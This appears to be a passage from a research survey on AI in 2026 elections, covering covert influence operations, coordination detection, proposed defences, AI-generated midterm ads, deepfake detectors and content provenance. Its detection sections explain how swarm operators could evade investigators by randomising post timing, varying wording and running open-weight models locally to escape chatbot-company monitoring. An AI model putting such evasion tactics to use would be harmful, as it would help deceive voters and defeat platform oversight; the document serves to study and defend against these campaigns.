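A campaign with far more posts achieved less. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by the threat intelligence company Alethea, describes how Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, targeted elections in the United States, Israel and France. Between 7 and 9 October, more than 50 fake personas on X posted in bursts timed to the second. More than 1,000 other accounts then quoted those posts, without adding any text, in replies to politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. Alethea estimates that these accounts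 produced at least 150,000 quote-posts. By 10 October, X had suspended many of the accounts, leaving about 38,000 of the quote-posts visible. The original posts drew little authentic engagement.

A fixed script could produce this pattern, so Doppelgänger does not qualify as a swarm. Alethea worries more about the infrastructure behind the accounts, including copies of real news sites that the operators had kept in reserve for 17 months.

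Another Russian operation, Storm-1516, shows how a covert campaign can get past this obstacle. In October 2026 it posted two fake videos about a Democratic Senate candidate from an account with few followers. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that a network of 15 suspected bots shared the post at once, and that about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos. One video had about 857,000 views within a day. AI probably helped to make the videos, but the claim reached its audience through established accounts, at least one of which had advertised for paid partnerships. Nobody has shown how many viewers believed it.

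The research firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew most of their attention from their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Graphika also identified accounts that posed as American voters and resembled Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network. In Associated Press' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, says the network has no chance of tipping a real political conversation. He considers it more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora. Measures of persuasion don't capture this harm, because a campaign can frighten its critics into silence without changing anyone's mind.

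Some operators are trying to automate more of the work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users asked for code that would log in to accounts automatically and manage interactions on several platforms. Such code would be a step towards the second level, or perhaps the third.

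Convincing fake personas have also become much more common. OECD's *AI-Generated Avatars Spread Pro-Trump Disinformation Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) describes realistic AI-generated avatars posing as Trump supporters. A New York Times investigation to which Alethea contributed found hundreds of AI-generated influencer accounts.

### Whether AI has increased the volume

Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026, according to *More sophistication, less slop*, an analysis by the American contractor Two Six Technologies. The number of accounts from each country stayed between 5,000 and 11,000. If AI were already flooding social media with covert propaganda, both figures should have risen. The analysts think the operators probably use AI to improve the content. This agrees with a finding, cited by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, that a state-backed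 campaign published more articles after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of credibility.

Figures from the midterms also show that inauthentic posts can draw few views. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) reports that the monitoring company Cyabra examined 274,000 posts about six campaigns. About one in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity, but real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. In the race for governor of Georgia, however, bots wrote a quarter of the replies to two candidates' posts. View counts may understate the effect, because readers look at replies to see what others think, and a false consensus would form there. Cyabra had no evidence that the activity changed anyone's vote and could not say who was behind it.

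All these figures come from campaigns that were caught, and a campaign that posts in synchronised bursts is much easier to catch than one whose accounts behave like separate people. The figures therefore support the claim that crude campaigns usually fail, but they are only weak evidence that nobody is running more careful ones.

### Mali and Ethiopia

Most of this evidence comes from the United States. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues consider what could happen in countries with armed conflict, few independent newsrooms and little attention from platforms.

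In Mali, the government, armed groups and foreign powers promote competing accounts of the war online, and citizens often report events before anyone can verify them. In one survey, about 68% of journalists and media professionals said they worried about censorship or censored themselves. If an AI swarm imitated citizen reporters, fewer professional journalists would be there to contradict it. The researchers chose Mali because they thought serious harm was especially likely there, so they do not treat it as typical of Africa.

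Ethiopia's government has more capacity to organise. It has built what researchers call a "media army" of officials, paid activists and influencers, with support from Ethiopians abroad. Former officials and pro-government accounts have shared AI-generated images and videos that support the country's campaign for access to the Red Sea. These people already divide up the work, target different audiences and adjust their messages to events, and AI could make each of those tasks cheaper without replacing anyone. The government has also adopted the language of fact-checking in its own communications.

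The researchers therefore expect campaigns that combine people and machines to arrive before autonomous swarms. In what they call "cyborg" propaganda, AI drafts many versions of a message, and real people choose, edit and post them from their own established accounts. A test that only checks whether a real person runs each account would miss the coordination.

Limited internet access reduces the direct reach of online influence campaigns. About 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. But the people online include journalists, teachers, politicians and religious leaders, who may repeat a claim on the radio or in person. People who hear it that way can't see the account that started it, and an online correction may never reach them.

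AI performs poorly in many African languages, which makes synthetic accounts clumsier but also weakens the tools that moderators and fact-checkers use. An attacker can hire a local speaker or write in French or English, while a platform has to understand whatever language people use. This seems to favour the attacker, although nobody has measured it.

### How investigators detect coordination

Investigators look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. They choose a trace, such as when an account posts or which posts it shares, and calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. They then work out how often independent users would match as closely, link the pairs that exceed this level, and examine the resulting clusters. Before and after the Dutch election of October 2025, for example, investigators mapped who retweeted the most popular political posts. Alliance4Europe's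 *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* reports that this exposed more than 550 fake accounts, most of them in West Africa. Some of the same assets reappeared before Hungary's election in April 2026.

Varied behaviour weakens this method because it avoids matches that would be very unlikely by chance. Suppose 10,000 people each post once a day at a random time. The chance that a given pair posts in the same minute on three days running is 1 in 1,440³, or about 1 in 3 billion. There are about 50 million pairs of accounts, so an investigator would expect no such match by chance, and even one is suspicious.

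An operator can respond by spreading each account's posts randomly over an hour. The investigator then has to look for accounts that post in the same hour, and the chance of an innocent match on three days rises to 1 in 24³, or 1 in 13,824. About 3,600 innocent pairs would match. Real people also tend to post at the same times, for instance during a debate, so there would be even more false alarms.

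Language models make it easy to vary the wording of posts as well as their timing. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to go further and train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of a genuine grassroots movement. Real movements are coordinated too, so a detector strict enough to catch the imitation might also suppress a real protest.

Other traces are harder to disguise. Doppelgänger's personas were created on two days in September, and most of its amplifying accounts on a single day in October. Its 16 throwaway web domains all sent readers through one server to three cloned news sites. Campaigns that need to send readers elsewhere or pay people leave evidence outside the text of their posts.

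Operators who use a hosted chatbot also reveal themselves to the company that runs it. In 2025 OpenAI exposed an operation it called Sneer Review, which wrote both posts and the replies to them. According to KPBS (2025), its members had also used ChatGPT to write a performance review describing how they set up the operation. If operators ran an open-weight model on their own computers instead, the chatbot company would have no record of their activity. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary hardware wrote political messages in the voices of different personas, though nobody has tested these models in a real campaign.

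Outsiders often cannot verify what a platform says it has found. X announced in October 2026 that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts linked to China, Russia and Iran, but it published no supporting evidence or breakdown by country, according to VOA's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to China, Russia and Iran*.

### Proposed defences and their risks

Schroeder and colleagues want to make attacks more expensive and more likely to be discovered, though they do not expect any defence to stop every swarm. They would rather judge whether accounts are authentic and independent than rule on what is true. The table lists their main proposals.

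| Defence | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Platforms scan live traffic for unlikely coordination, and the public can see audits. | Governments could enforce the rules selectively against platforms they dislike. |
| "AI shields" | Users see which posts probably come from a swarm and can hide them. | Swarms could report their opponents and approve their own posts. |
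| Proof that a human is present | Accounts show that a person controls them, ideally without revealing a name. | Many people lack identity documents, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. |
| Labelled defensive agents | Openly identified bots post corrections and warnings. | A government could use them to promote itself or drown out dissent. |
| Commercial penalties | Platforms pay nothing for content that swarms spread, and discount fake engagement. | Inflated engagement can raise a platform's revenue. |
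| An "AI Influence Observatory" | Universities, charities and international bodies pool evidence and publish verified incidents. | It needs data that platforms may not want to share. |

The researchers also propose testing detectors on simulated swarms in artificial social networks. This would help against tactics defenders can imagine, but a detector that catches every simulated swarm may still miss a real one that behaves differently.

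Requiring proof that a human is behind each account most directly counters the false impression that many people are speaking, because it limits how many voices one operator can have. It does little against "cyborg" propaganda, in which the accounts belong to real people. It could also endanger activists in repressive countries if the state could obtain the names behind the accounts. Schroeder and colleagues therefore recommend letting verified people post anonymously.

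They also suggest small subscription fees. A fee of $1 a month would cost the operator of 1,000 accounts $1,000 a month, which might deter a spammer but not a government. The cost would be more serious if the platform suspended fake accounts quickly, so that the operator had to keep paying for new ones.

Some defences fail for political reasons. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended fake accounts linked to the government, and the authorities responded by blocking public access to Facebook. Politicians in democracies may also resist rules that would restrict their own campaigns, and Schroeder and colleagues count domestic elites among the most prolific sources of manipulation.

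### Why benign swarms may not cancel malicious ones

If AI makes it cheap to run thousands of accounts, people trying to counter manipulation could run them too, but Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons why these defenders would be at a disadvantage. Platforms often reward messages that appeal to outrage, fear and group loyalty, which manipulators exploit, more than careful and civil ones. And people who want to protect public debate can't ethically use the deception, impersonation and emotional exploitation that make malicious swarms effective. The researchers offer no experiment that sets one swarm against another, so their argument depends on whether these disadvantages are as large as they suppose.

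In one-to-one conversation, an AI agent seems to lose little persuasive power by being honest. The debunking chatbots described earlier worked mainly by presenting evidence, and an honest agent can use all the evidence it finds.

A false consensus, however, depends on how many people seem to agree rather than on the quality of anyone's argument, and an openly labelled bot does not count as another person. The ethical constraint therefore rules out the defender's main way of responding. In the example of the 101 voters, an honest defender cannot add 20 votes for the correct answer without pretending that 20 more people hold it.

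The defender could give up the constraint and run secret accounts too. If the attacker and defender each have 1,000 accounts, they cancel out, and the real voters again produce the right majority about 98% of the time. But if the defender falls 20 accounts short, an error of 2%, the result is no better than a coin toss. If the defender has many more accounts than the attacker, the defender's answer wins whether or not it is correct. Readers would learn which operator had the larger swarm, but almost nothing about what the public thinks.

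Removing fake accounts does not have this problem, because every removal brings the count closer to the views of real people. The defender also doesn't need to know which answer is right. Detection and proof of a human presence both have difficulties, but these advantages favour them over counter-swarms.

The argument about attention is less certain. Outrage may spread well, but most of the covert accounts exposed in 2026 failed to find an audience. In 2016, the average American feed in the study contained over 25 times as many posts from national news media as from Russian accounts. Institutions that people already follow can reply under their own names without building a swarm, though this advantage would shrink if audiences moved to private groups or stopped following the news.

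Schroeder and colleagues would allow labelled agents to correct false claims and warn the communities under attack, provided that independent overseers can check how the agents are used. They want such agents to be precise and few, since a platform full of defensive bots would also drown out human voices. In most cases, they would deploy the agents only after someone had detected and verified the manipulation, which would limit how quickly the agents could respond.

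## AI-generated advertising in the 2026 US midterm elections

Before the midterm elections for Congress and many state offices on 3 November 2026, American candidates and political committees paid to run AI-generated advertisements on television and online. Paying for placement gave them an audience, which most of the covert campaigns that investigators exposed that year struggled to find.

### What the Wesleyan Media Project counted

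The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that has studied American political advertising since 2010, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 election cycle and at least $187 million for 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) described this as a more than 3,000-fold increase.

| Count published | Ads | Spending | Republican share | Ads with an AI label |
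|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 83% of spending | 31% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 88% of spending | 27% |
| Around election day | close to 300 | $187 million | over 90% of spending | no figure |

The first two rows come from the project's releases, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Most of the October figures come from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The final figures come from KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* and CNA's account of the election.

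The dollar figures are the tracking firm AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors spent to run the ads. The amounts are large compared with 2024 but small as a share of all political advertising. Winslow, in *Study*, gave a projection of $11.6 billion for all political advertising in the cycle, of which the known AI ads would be about 1.6%.

The researchers find AI ads by searching for AI disclaimers, following reports from journalists and AdImpact, and having student coders flag footage that looks synthetic, which the project's team then confirms. These methods catch a scene of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate for governor of Maine on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash, but they can easily miss an AI-made handshake that replaces stock footage. The researchers therefore call their total an undercount.

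The method probably distorts the other figures too. Labelled ads are easier to find, so the true share with a label may be below 27%. The student coding had just started in May, so better searching may account for some of the later growth. And if Democrats used AI in less conspicuous ways, the reported Republican share is too high.

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) looked for less conspicuous uses of AI. They identified 12,977 candidates who ran for American offices from 2023 to 2025 and ran AI detectors on the websites, emails and X posts they could find. On their measure of AI use, Republicans scored about 5% higher than Democrats, and incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers. The gap between the parties was much smaller in everyday campaign material than in the 2026 ads, though the study did not cover 2026 or outside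 groups.

The detectors flagged 7.6% of the texts and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated, but the figure for images is unreliable. In a test on 340 pictures, half of them AI-made, the image detector wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 that were not AI-made, or roughly 10%. At that rate, it would have flagged more than 6.1% of the campaigns' images even if none of them were AI-made.

### The synthetic candidates

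James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the Senate, released an 85-second video in which a synthetic Talarico speaks into the camera. *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, by Dale, reports that the figure reads excerpts from Talarico's real old tweets about race, religion and transgender issues. Between excerpts it praises the tweets with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching", which there is no evidence that Talarico ever made.

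A narrator calls the video a "dramatic reading", and the words "AI GENERATED" stay on screen for almost its whole length, but they are small, mostly faint and in a bottom corner. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, did not notice them when he first watched it. A person familiar with the committee's thinking defended the ad by saying that the words were Talarico's own, but had no comment on the added remarks. Most of the script would have passed a check of its quotations. The ad deceived mainly through the performance, which made it look as though Talarico was still proud of the tweets.

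A September ad from Talarico's Republican opponent, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, was less faithful to the record. According to The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*, it shows Talarico using crayons to write "let there be six genders" in a Bible and calling himself "a Christian who hates Christianity". The ad includes an on-screen code for donating to Paxton.

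A few weeks earlier, the conservative group Citizens for Sanity had shown Talarico singing as Maria from *The Sound of Music*. Few people would mistake that for real footage, but it still left his campaign with a difficult choice. The Bulwark's *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache* explains that condemning the ad would bring it more viewers, while ignoring it meant trusting voters to miss it or see through it. Talarico did condemn the crayon ad. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that his own ads began ending with the line "Made by humans, not A.I."

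In Michigan, an ad against the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, who is Muslim, showed him laughing over a board game whose cards read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". It also included a fabricated family photograph with four veiled women. NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) identifies the sponsor as Front Line Action, a committee aligned with the Republican senator Ted Cruz. The ad carried a statement that AI had created it "in whole or in part", without specifying which parts. Another committee's ad, which put the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff in a beauty salon, had no AI label.

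Democrats also used AI, though much less in paid advertising. In 2025 Esther Kim Varet, a candidate for the House in California, released an ad with three invented speakers, one of whom says they were created with AI prompts. She told Spectrum News, in *Campaign ad utilizes artificial intelligence, raise questions about 2026 impact* (2025), that her husband had made it in half an hour over lunch and that a conventional version would have cost half a million dollars. Such savings may let campaigns that cannot afford a film crew make ads they otherwise could not.

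### State laws and the missing federal rule

No federal rule requires political advertisements to disclose their use of AI. A bill against deceptive AI in elections had sponsors from both parties by 2025 but made no progress. In October 2026, Congresswoman Shontel Brown proposed requiring altered or simulated footage of candidates to carry a disclaimer or an "AI" symbol similar to the copyright sign. Opponents of federal rules argue that such rules would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

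That leaves the states. In March 2026, 28 of them had laws on AI in political ads, most of which required disclosure rather than banning anything, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. By the election there were about 30. These laws have large gaps:

- **Timing.** Most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. Texas makes it a crime, with up to a year in jail, to publish a deepfake meant to deceive voters, but only in the last 30 days. The committee's Talarico video appeared in March.
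- **Office.** Common Dreams notes that the Texas law covers only state races, so it would not have protected a candidate for the US Senate even in October. Wisconsin's law has a similar gap, as Truthout's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* reports. When a congressman there posted AI videos of his challenger, her lawyers could accuse him only of violating the law's spirit.
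- **Definition.** Nearly all the disclosure laws cover only "materially deceptive" content. Minnesota bans a deepfake only if a reasonable person would believe it, so the more absurd an ad is, the safer its sponsor.

The laws seem to have had little effect on labelling. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), by the Wesleyan project's directors, reports disclaimers on 29% of AI ads in states with a law and 32% in states without one. The directors call the comparison imperfect because some of the ads fell outside their state's law and others aired before it took effect.

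In a stricter comparison, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether candidates in a state used less AI once its law was in force, compared with the same state earlier and with other states in the same year. They found no difference for all offices combined. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI under a state law, but the researchers do not claim that the laws caused this. They also searched the candidates' websites for acknowledgements of AI and found one.

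Better compliance with disclaimer rules might not protect voters much. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers do not stop false ads from persuading people. Labels can still help journalists and researchers find the ads. A ban on ads that show opponents saying things they never said would go further and would probably be popular. UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) describes a survey in which 95% of respondents called the practice unacceptable. But a ban would have to allow satire, and sponsors would claim that exception for ads such as one showing an opponent in a bodice singing a show tune.

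### Why the result does not measure the ads

Talarico and El-Sayed both won. So did Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, whose opponent had run an ad showing her strolling through a park promoting a "political delusion pill". These results cannot show that the ads failed, though some strategists concluded that they had.

The Democrats won by a landslide across the country, as many polls had predicted. KJZZ's *Democrats — and Elon Musk — continue to dominate midterm campaign fundraising* (2026) describes an electorate unhappy about a war in Iran, fuel costs and rising prices. In Texas, Talarico raised about $60 million in three months, which his campaign called a record, while Paxton had faced legal and ethical questions for years. Talarico could have won whether the AI ads cost him a percentage point or angered voters and gained him one.

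Judged by who won, conventional advertising would also seem ineffective. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports that sponsors spent $96 million on ads in the Texas Senate race between 28 September and 11 October, only 27% of it for the Democrat. Paxton, the Republican, still lost, but few people would conclude that television advertising does nothing. In the primary, Paxton's campaign ran a deepfake of his Republican rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. But Cornyn had answered with an AI ad of his own, so that result doesn't show whether AI ads work either.

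An experiment would need to assign people at random to see the AI ad, a conventional ad making the same accusation, or something unrelated. Without the conventional ad, researchers could not tell the effect of AI from the effect of the accusation. It would also need to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

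n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the share who support the candidate. In an even race, detecting a one-point change (d = 0.01) takes about 40,000 people per group. A rating scale needs fewer, but a lower rating is not a lost vote.

Researchers do not appear to have published such an experiment on the 2026 ads. The nearest evidence is a Utah Valley University study of other material, which found that deepfakes sway opinion about as effectively as real media (KSL, *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, 2026). If that holds for campaign ads, a synthetic attack ad should work about as well as a filmed one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) studied how voters judge parties that use AI. Their three studies, with over 7,600 Americans, found a general dislike of AI in campaigns.

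The ads may have been meant mainly to mobilise supporters and raise money. New York University's Center for Technology Policy has suggested that AI ads are better at this than at changing anyone's choice of candidate. The donation code on Paxton's crayon ad fits that view, and so do the petition experiments, in which most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed.

### The argument that demand is the limit

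Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Their main argument was that more misinformation changes little unless more people start looking for it. The internet already holds far more false content than anyone could read, yet most people see little of it because they rely mainly on established news sources. The small group who consume a lot of it tend to have strong political views or little trust in institutions, and they can find what they want without AI.

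They made similar arguments about quality and personalisation. People could fake photographs long before AI, but a real picture with a false caption is easier to make and is often enough to mislead people. A message written for one person still has to reach that person, and political targeting has tended to have small effects.

The midterms only partly test this, because advertisers do not depend on demand. They pay to show a message to people who did not ask for it. They are limited by their airtime budgets, which AI does not increase by much. If a committee makes ten versions of an ad instead of one but spends the same amount on airtime, it can show each version only a tenth as often, and viewers see as many ads as before. In this respect the election supports the sceptics, since AI ads were a small part of what voters saw even though they were cheap to produce.

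AI did help some sponsors get free publicity. Front Line Action reported spending just over $92,000 on advertising against El-Sayed, about 0.2% of what all sponsors spent on his race in two weeks of the autumn, yet news agencies described the board-game ad to readers around the world. Dale reports that the Republican Senate committee saw little downside to such coverage, because outrage also spreads the message. However, the coverage also told readers that the footage was fake, and many of them could not vote in Michigan. Editors may also lose interest once deepfakes are routine.

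An ad that gets attention may not be remembered or believed. Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, told CBS News, in *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026), that even a fake people recognise "sticks in one's mind". But a programmer in Dallas told NPR that he remembered thinking the ads were obviously fake and could not recall any details. Neither remark is a measurement. AI ads did not stop a national swing towards the party they mostly attacked, which is evidence against the strongest fears about them. The result is still consistent with either no effect or an effect of a point or two, which would be enough to decide a close race.

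### What could change by 2028

Many of the 2026 ads were too absurd to believe. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist in Texas, expects that by 2028 viewers will be unable to tell AI ads from filmed ones. If fakes already persuade about as well as real footage, as the Utah study suggests, better pictures alone may add little. The greater danger is what a believable fake can show. Real footage of a candidate taking a bribe could end a campaign, and a convincing forgery might do the same if it appeared the day before the vote, too late to check. Simon, Altay and Mercier's point about quality is weaker here, because a false caption can rarely supply a scene that damaging.

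Steinhauser also expects campaigns to aim AI ads at individuals, using data about their online behavior. This targeting may not help much, since personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in the persuasion experiments. But those chatbots were trying to change opinions. A campaign could instead use the data to find supporters who might not vote and remind them of the issue they care about most, which may be easier.

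Conversational AI is the most serious challenge to the sceptics' view. In experiments, newer chatbots have been more persuasive than a campaign video. Demand still limits a campaign's own chatbot as much as Simon and colleagues say, but it is much less of a limit for the general assistants that voters already consult about politics.

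## Detecting and labelling AI-generated video, audio and images

Many people already struggle to tell AI-generated video from real footage, at least in short, silent clips. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers five-second videos of one person speaking, and the volunteers identified only 52.6% of the AI-generated ones.

Defenders can build software that recognises fakes, or they can have cameras and AI systems attach a mark that anyone can check later.

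### What a detector learns

A detector is usually a neural network that developers train on many images or videos labelled "real" or "fake". The network gives each item a score, and training adjusts it until fakes tend to score higher than real items. Developers don't specify what to look for, so the network learns whatever separates the two groups, including patterns that no viewer would notice. For example, many image generators create a compressed version of a picture, then use a component called a decoder to expand it to full size. The expansion leaves faint regularities among neighbouring pixels that a detector can learn to recognise.

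Such regularities differ between generators, so a detector can fail on a generator it wasn't trained on. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested the detector sold by their company, BitMind, on images from 21 generators. It was almost perfect on 18 of them. It did worst on Hourglass, which produces pixels directly and has no decoder. Miyachi and Uys suspect that the detector relies partly on traces left by decoders, but this explanation is incomplete, because the detector did well on some other generators that also lack a decoder.

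Researchers compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If someone picks one fake and one real item at random, the AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that the detector gives the fake the higher score:

AUROC = 100 × P(score of a random fake > score of a random real item)

Guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. A detector that scores below 50 tends to rate real items as more suspicious than fakes.

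AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks items. To act on the scores, a user also needs a threshold above which the detector flags an item as fake. A detector with a good AUROC and a badly chosen threshold will still make many wrong decisions.

### People and detectors on the newest videos

Shykula and colleagues started from 271 real clips of people talking to a camera, giving official statements or sitting in a studio. They had an AI model describe each scene, then gave the descriptions to seven recent video generators, which produced 2,420 fakes. The fakes show much the same scenes as the real clips, so a detector can't separate the two groups just by how tidy the backgrounds are.

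The DF26 researchers tested nine detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of videos with manipulated faces. GenD-PE, which two of them had helped develop, did best with an AUROC of 69.7, down from 89.9 on Celeb-DF++, an older test of face swaps and animated faces. DFD-FCG, which had scored highest on that older test, fell from 94.3 to 49.8, no better than guessing. Older deepfakes usually alter a face within real footage, while the new generators create the whole scene, so many of the traces these detectors learned are probably absent.

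The volunteers recognised 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the fakes. That is somewhat better than guessing, although Shykula and colleagues describe the figure for fakes as near chance. The volunteers called 24% of real clips fake, so if they had seen no difference, they would also have called about 24% of the fakes fake. This happened with one generator, LTX 2.3, when it animated the opening frame of a real video, and people caught 25.2% of those clips.

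People and detectors often failed on different videos. Three of the detectors scored around 80 on the LTX clips that fooled almost everyone. People caught 76.5% of the Grok Imagine clips, while eight of the nine detectors scored below 50 on them. A newsroom could therefore gain from using both people and detectors.

The volunteers were mostly students at technical universities, and they knew some clips were fake, which a person scrolling through a feed may not suspect. The clips were silent and lasted only five seconds, so longer ones might have contained more clues.

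The researchers then retrained GenD-PE on official-statement videos from just one new generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on the other two kinds of scene. The table gives its AUROC on videos from five generators not used in this training.

| Generator of the test videos | Trained on older face manipulations | Retrained on HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 66.5 | 96.8 |
| Veo 3.1 | 76.6 | 95.6 |
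| Wan 2.6 | 88.3 | 93.1 |
| Kling 3.0 | 71.0 | 69.9 |
| LTX 2.3, from a real first frame | 86.5 | 67.0 |

Much of the failure therefore came from outdated training data, and a small amount of new data fixed it for some generators. But the new data didn't improve detection on Kling and made it worse on LTX. Retraining on Wan 2.2 left the detector's average performance almost unchanged, and retraining on LTX lowered it. A developer can't easily tell in advance which new examples will help.

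### Fakes that people met online

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues collected deepfakes that had circulated in 2024, in 52 languages. On these deepfakes, the AUROC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

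Political material is no easier for detectors to classify. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and genuine items that people had called fake. Most of the items were on X, often at low resolution. The best detector from a university or government programme scored 74.8 on the images and 73.7 on the videos.

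Paid tools provide some contrary evidence. The best one scored about 96 on the images, although the best dedicated video tool scored only 78. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored 85 on the videos but classified 37% of the fake ones as real. Buyers also can't rely on advertised accuracy. Several companies claimed more than 98%, but four of the nine image tools that Lin and colleagues tested were right less than 65% of the time.

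About 82% of the videos in this test were fake, so a program that called every video fake would have been right about 82% of the time without being useful. None of the three commercial video detectors was that accurate. A detector's accuracy therefore means little unless one knows what share of the items were fake.

Many users download a free detector and run it unchanged. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 such detectors on images from 291 generators. The best averaged 75.0% accuracy. On images from three modern generators, Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7, the detectors' average accuracy was only 18% to 30%, because they classified most of the images as real. Performance varied widely among detectors with the same design but different training data, and a detector that did well on one dataset could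 rank near the bottom on another.

### Detectors that keep training

BitMind tries to avoid outdated data by running a permanent competition. Some participants earn rewards for generating fakes and others for submitting detectors that catch them. New fakes enter about every four hours. The company builds its product from the results.

To measure the effect of this, Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of the product on a fixed set of media from recent generators. Between November 2025 and April 2026, its AUROC rose from 84.2 to 90.2 on images and from 86.4 to 93.6 on videos. The later versions had trained on other media from the same generators, so the improvement shows how fast a detector can catch up with generators once it has trained on their output. The November version had no such training and still scored well above chance, so a detector with broad and fairly recent training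 data does not collapse on new generators as the older ones did on DF26.

The April version also flagged 92% of fake images and 80% of fake videos that participants made more than two months after its training ended. The vendor ran these tests on its own product, though it has published its testing software.

Platforms can also hide traces of AI generation when they compress and shrink uploads, and forgers can hide them by blurring a fake on purpose. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entries in a competition on damaged images combined several large models and trained on deliberately degraded images.

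Detectors therefore need continual updating. For each important new generator, defenders have to obtain examples of its output, retrain the detector and distribute the update. Until they do, an attacker using that generator has an advantage. A delay of a few weeks could be too long during an election campaign.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos. It flags 90 fakes and 495 real videos (5% of 9,900), so only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct.

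The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (f × c) / (f × c + (1 − f) × w)

where f is the share of videos that are fake, c is the share of fakes the detector catches and w is the share of real videos it wrongly flags. If half of the videos were fake, the same detector's flags would be right about 95% of the time. Many tests contain a far larger share of fakes than an ordinary feed probably does. DF26, for instance, has about nine fakes for every real clip.

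In the example, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9% for even half of its flags to be right. A stricter threshold can do this, but it lets more fakes through. When Miyachi and Uys allowed their detector to flag only 1% of real items in Deepfake-Eval-2024, it caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. Among the 10,000 videos in the example, it would catch 24 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 99 real videos.

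Flags are still useful for deciding which videos people should check. With the original detector, human reviewers would examine 585 videos instead of 10,000, and 90 of the 100 fakes would be among them. A platform that labelled every flagged video as fake without review would mislabel 495 real ones, and each wrong label would make it easier to dismiss real footage.

### Signed records of origin

An alternative to detecting fakes is to help honest people prove where their material came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for this, and records that follow it are called Content Credentials.

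1. A camera or editing program writes a record of how it made or changed the file.
2. It computes a short digital fingerprint of the content and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key.
4. Anyone can use a matching public key to check the signature, and can compare the fingerprint with the file.

If someone alters the picture without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. A valid record proves that a particular signer vouched for the file and its history, but not that the scene was genuine or that a caption describes it correctly.

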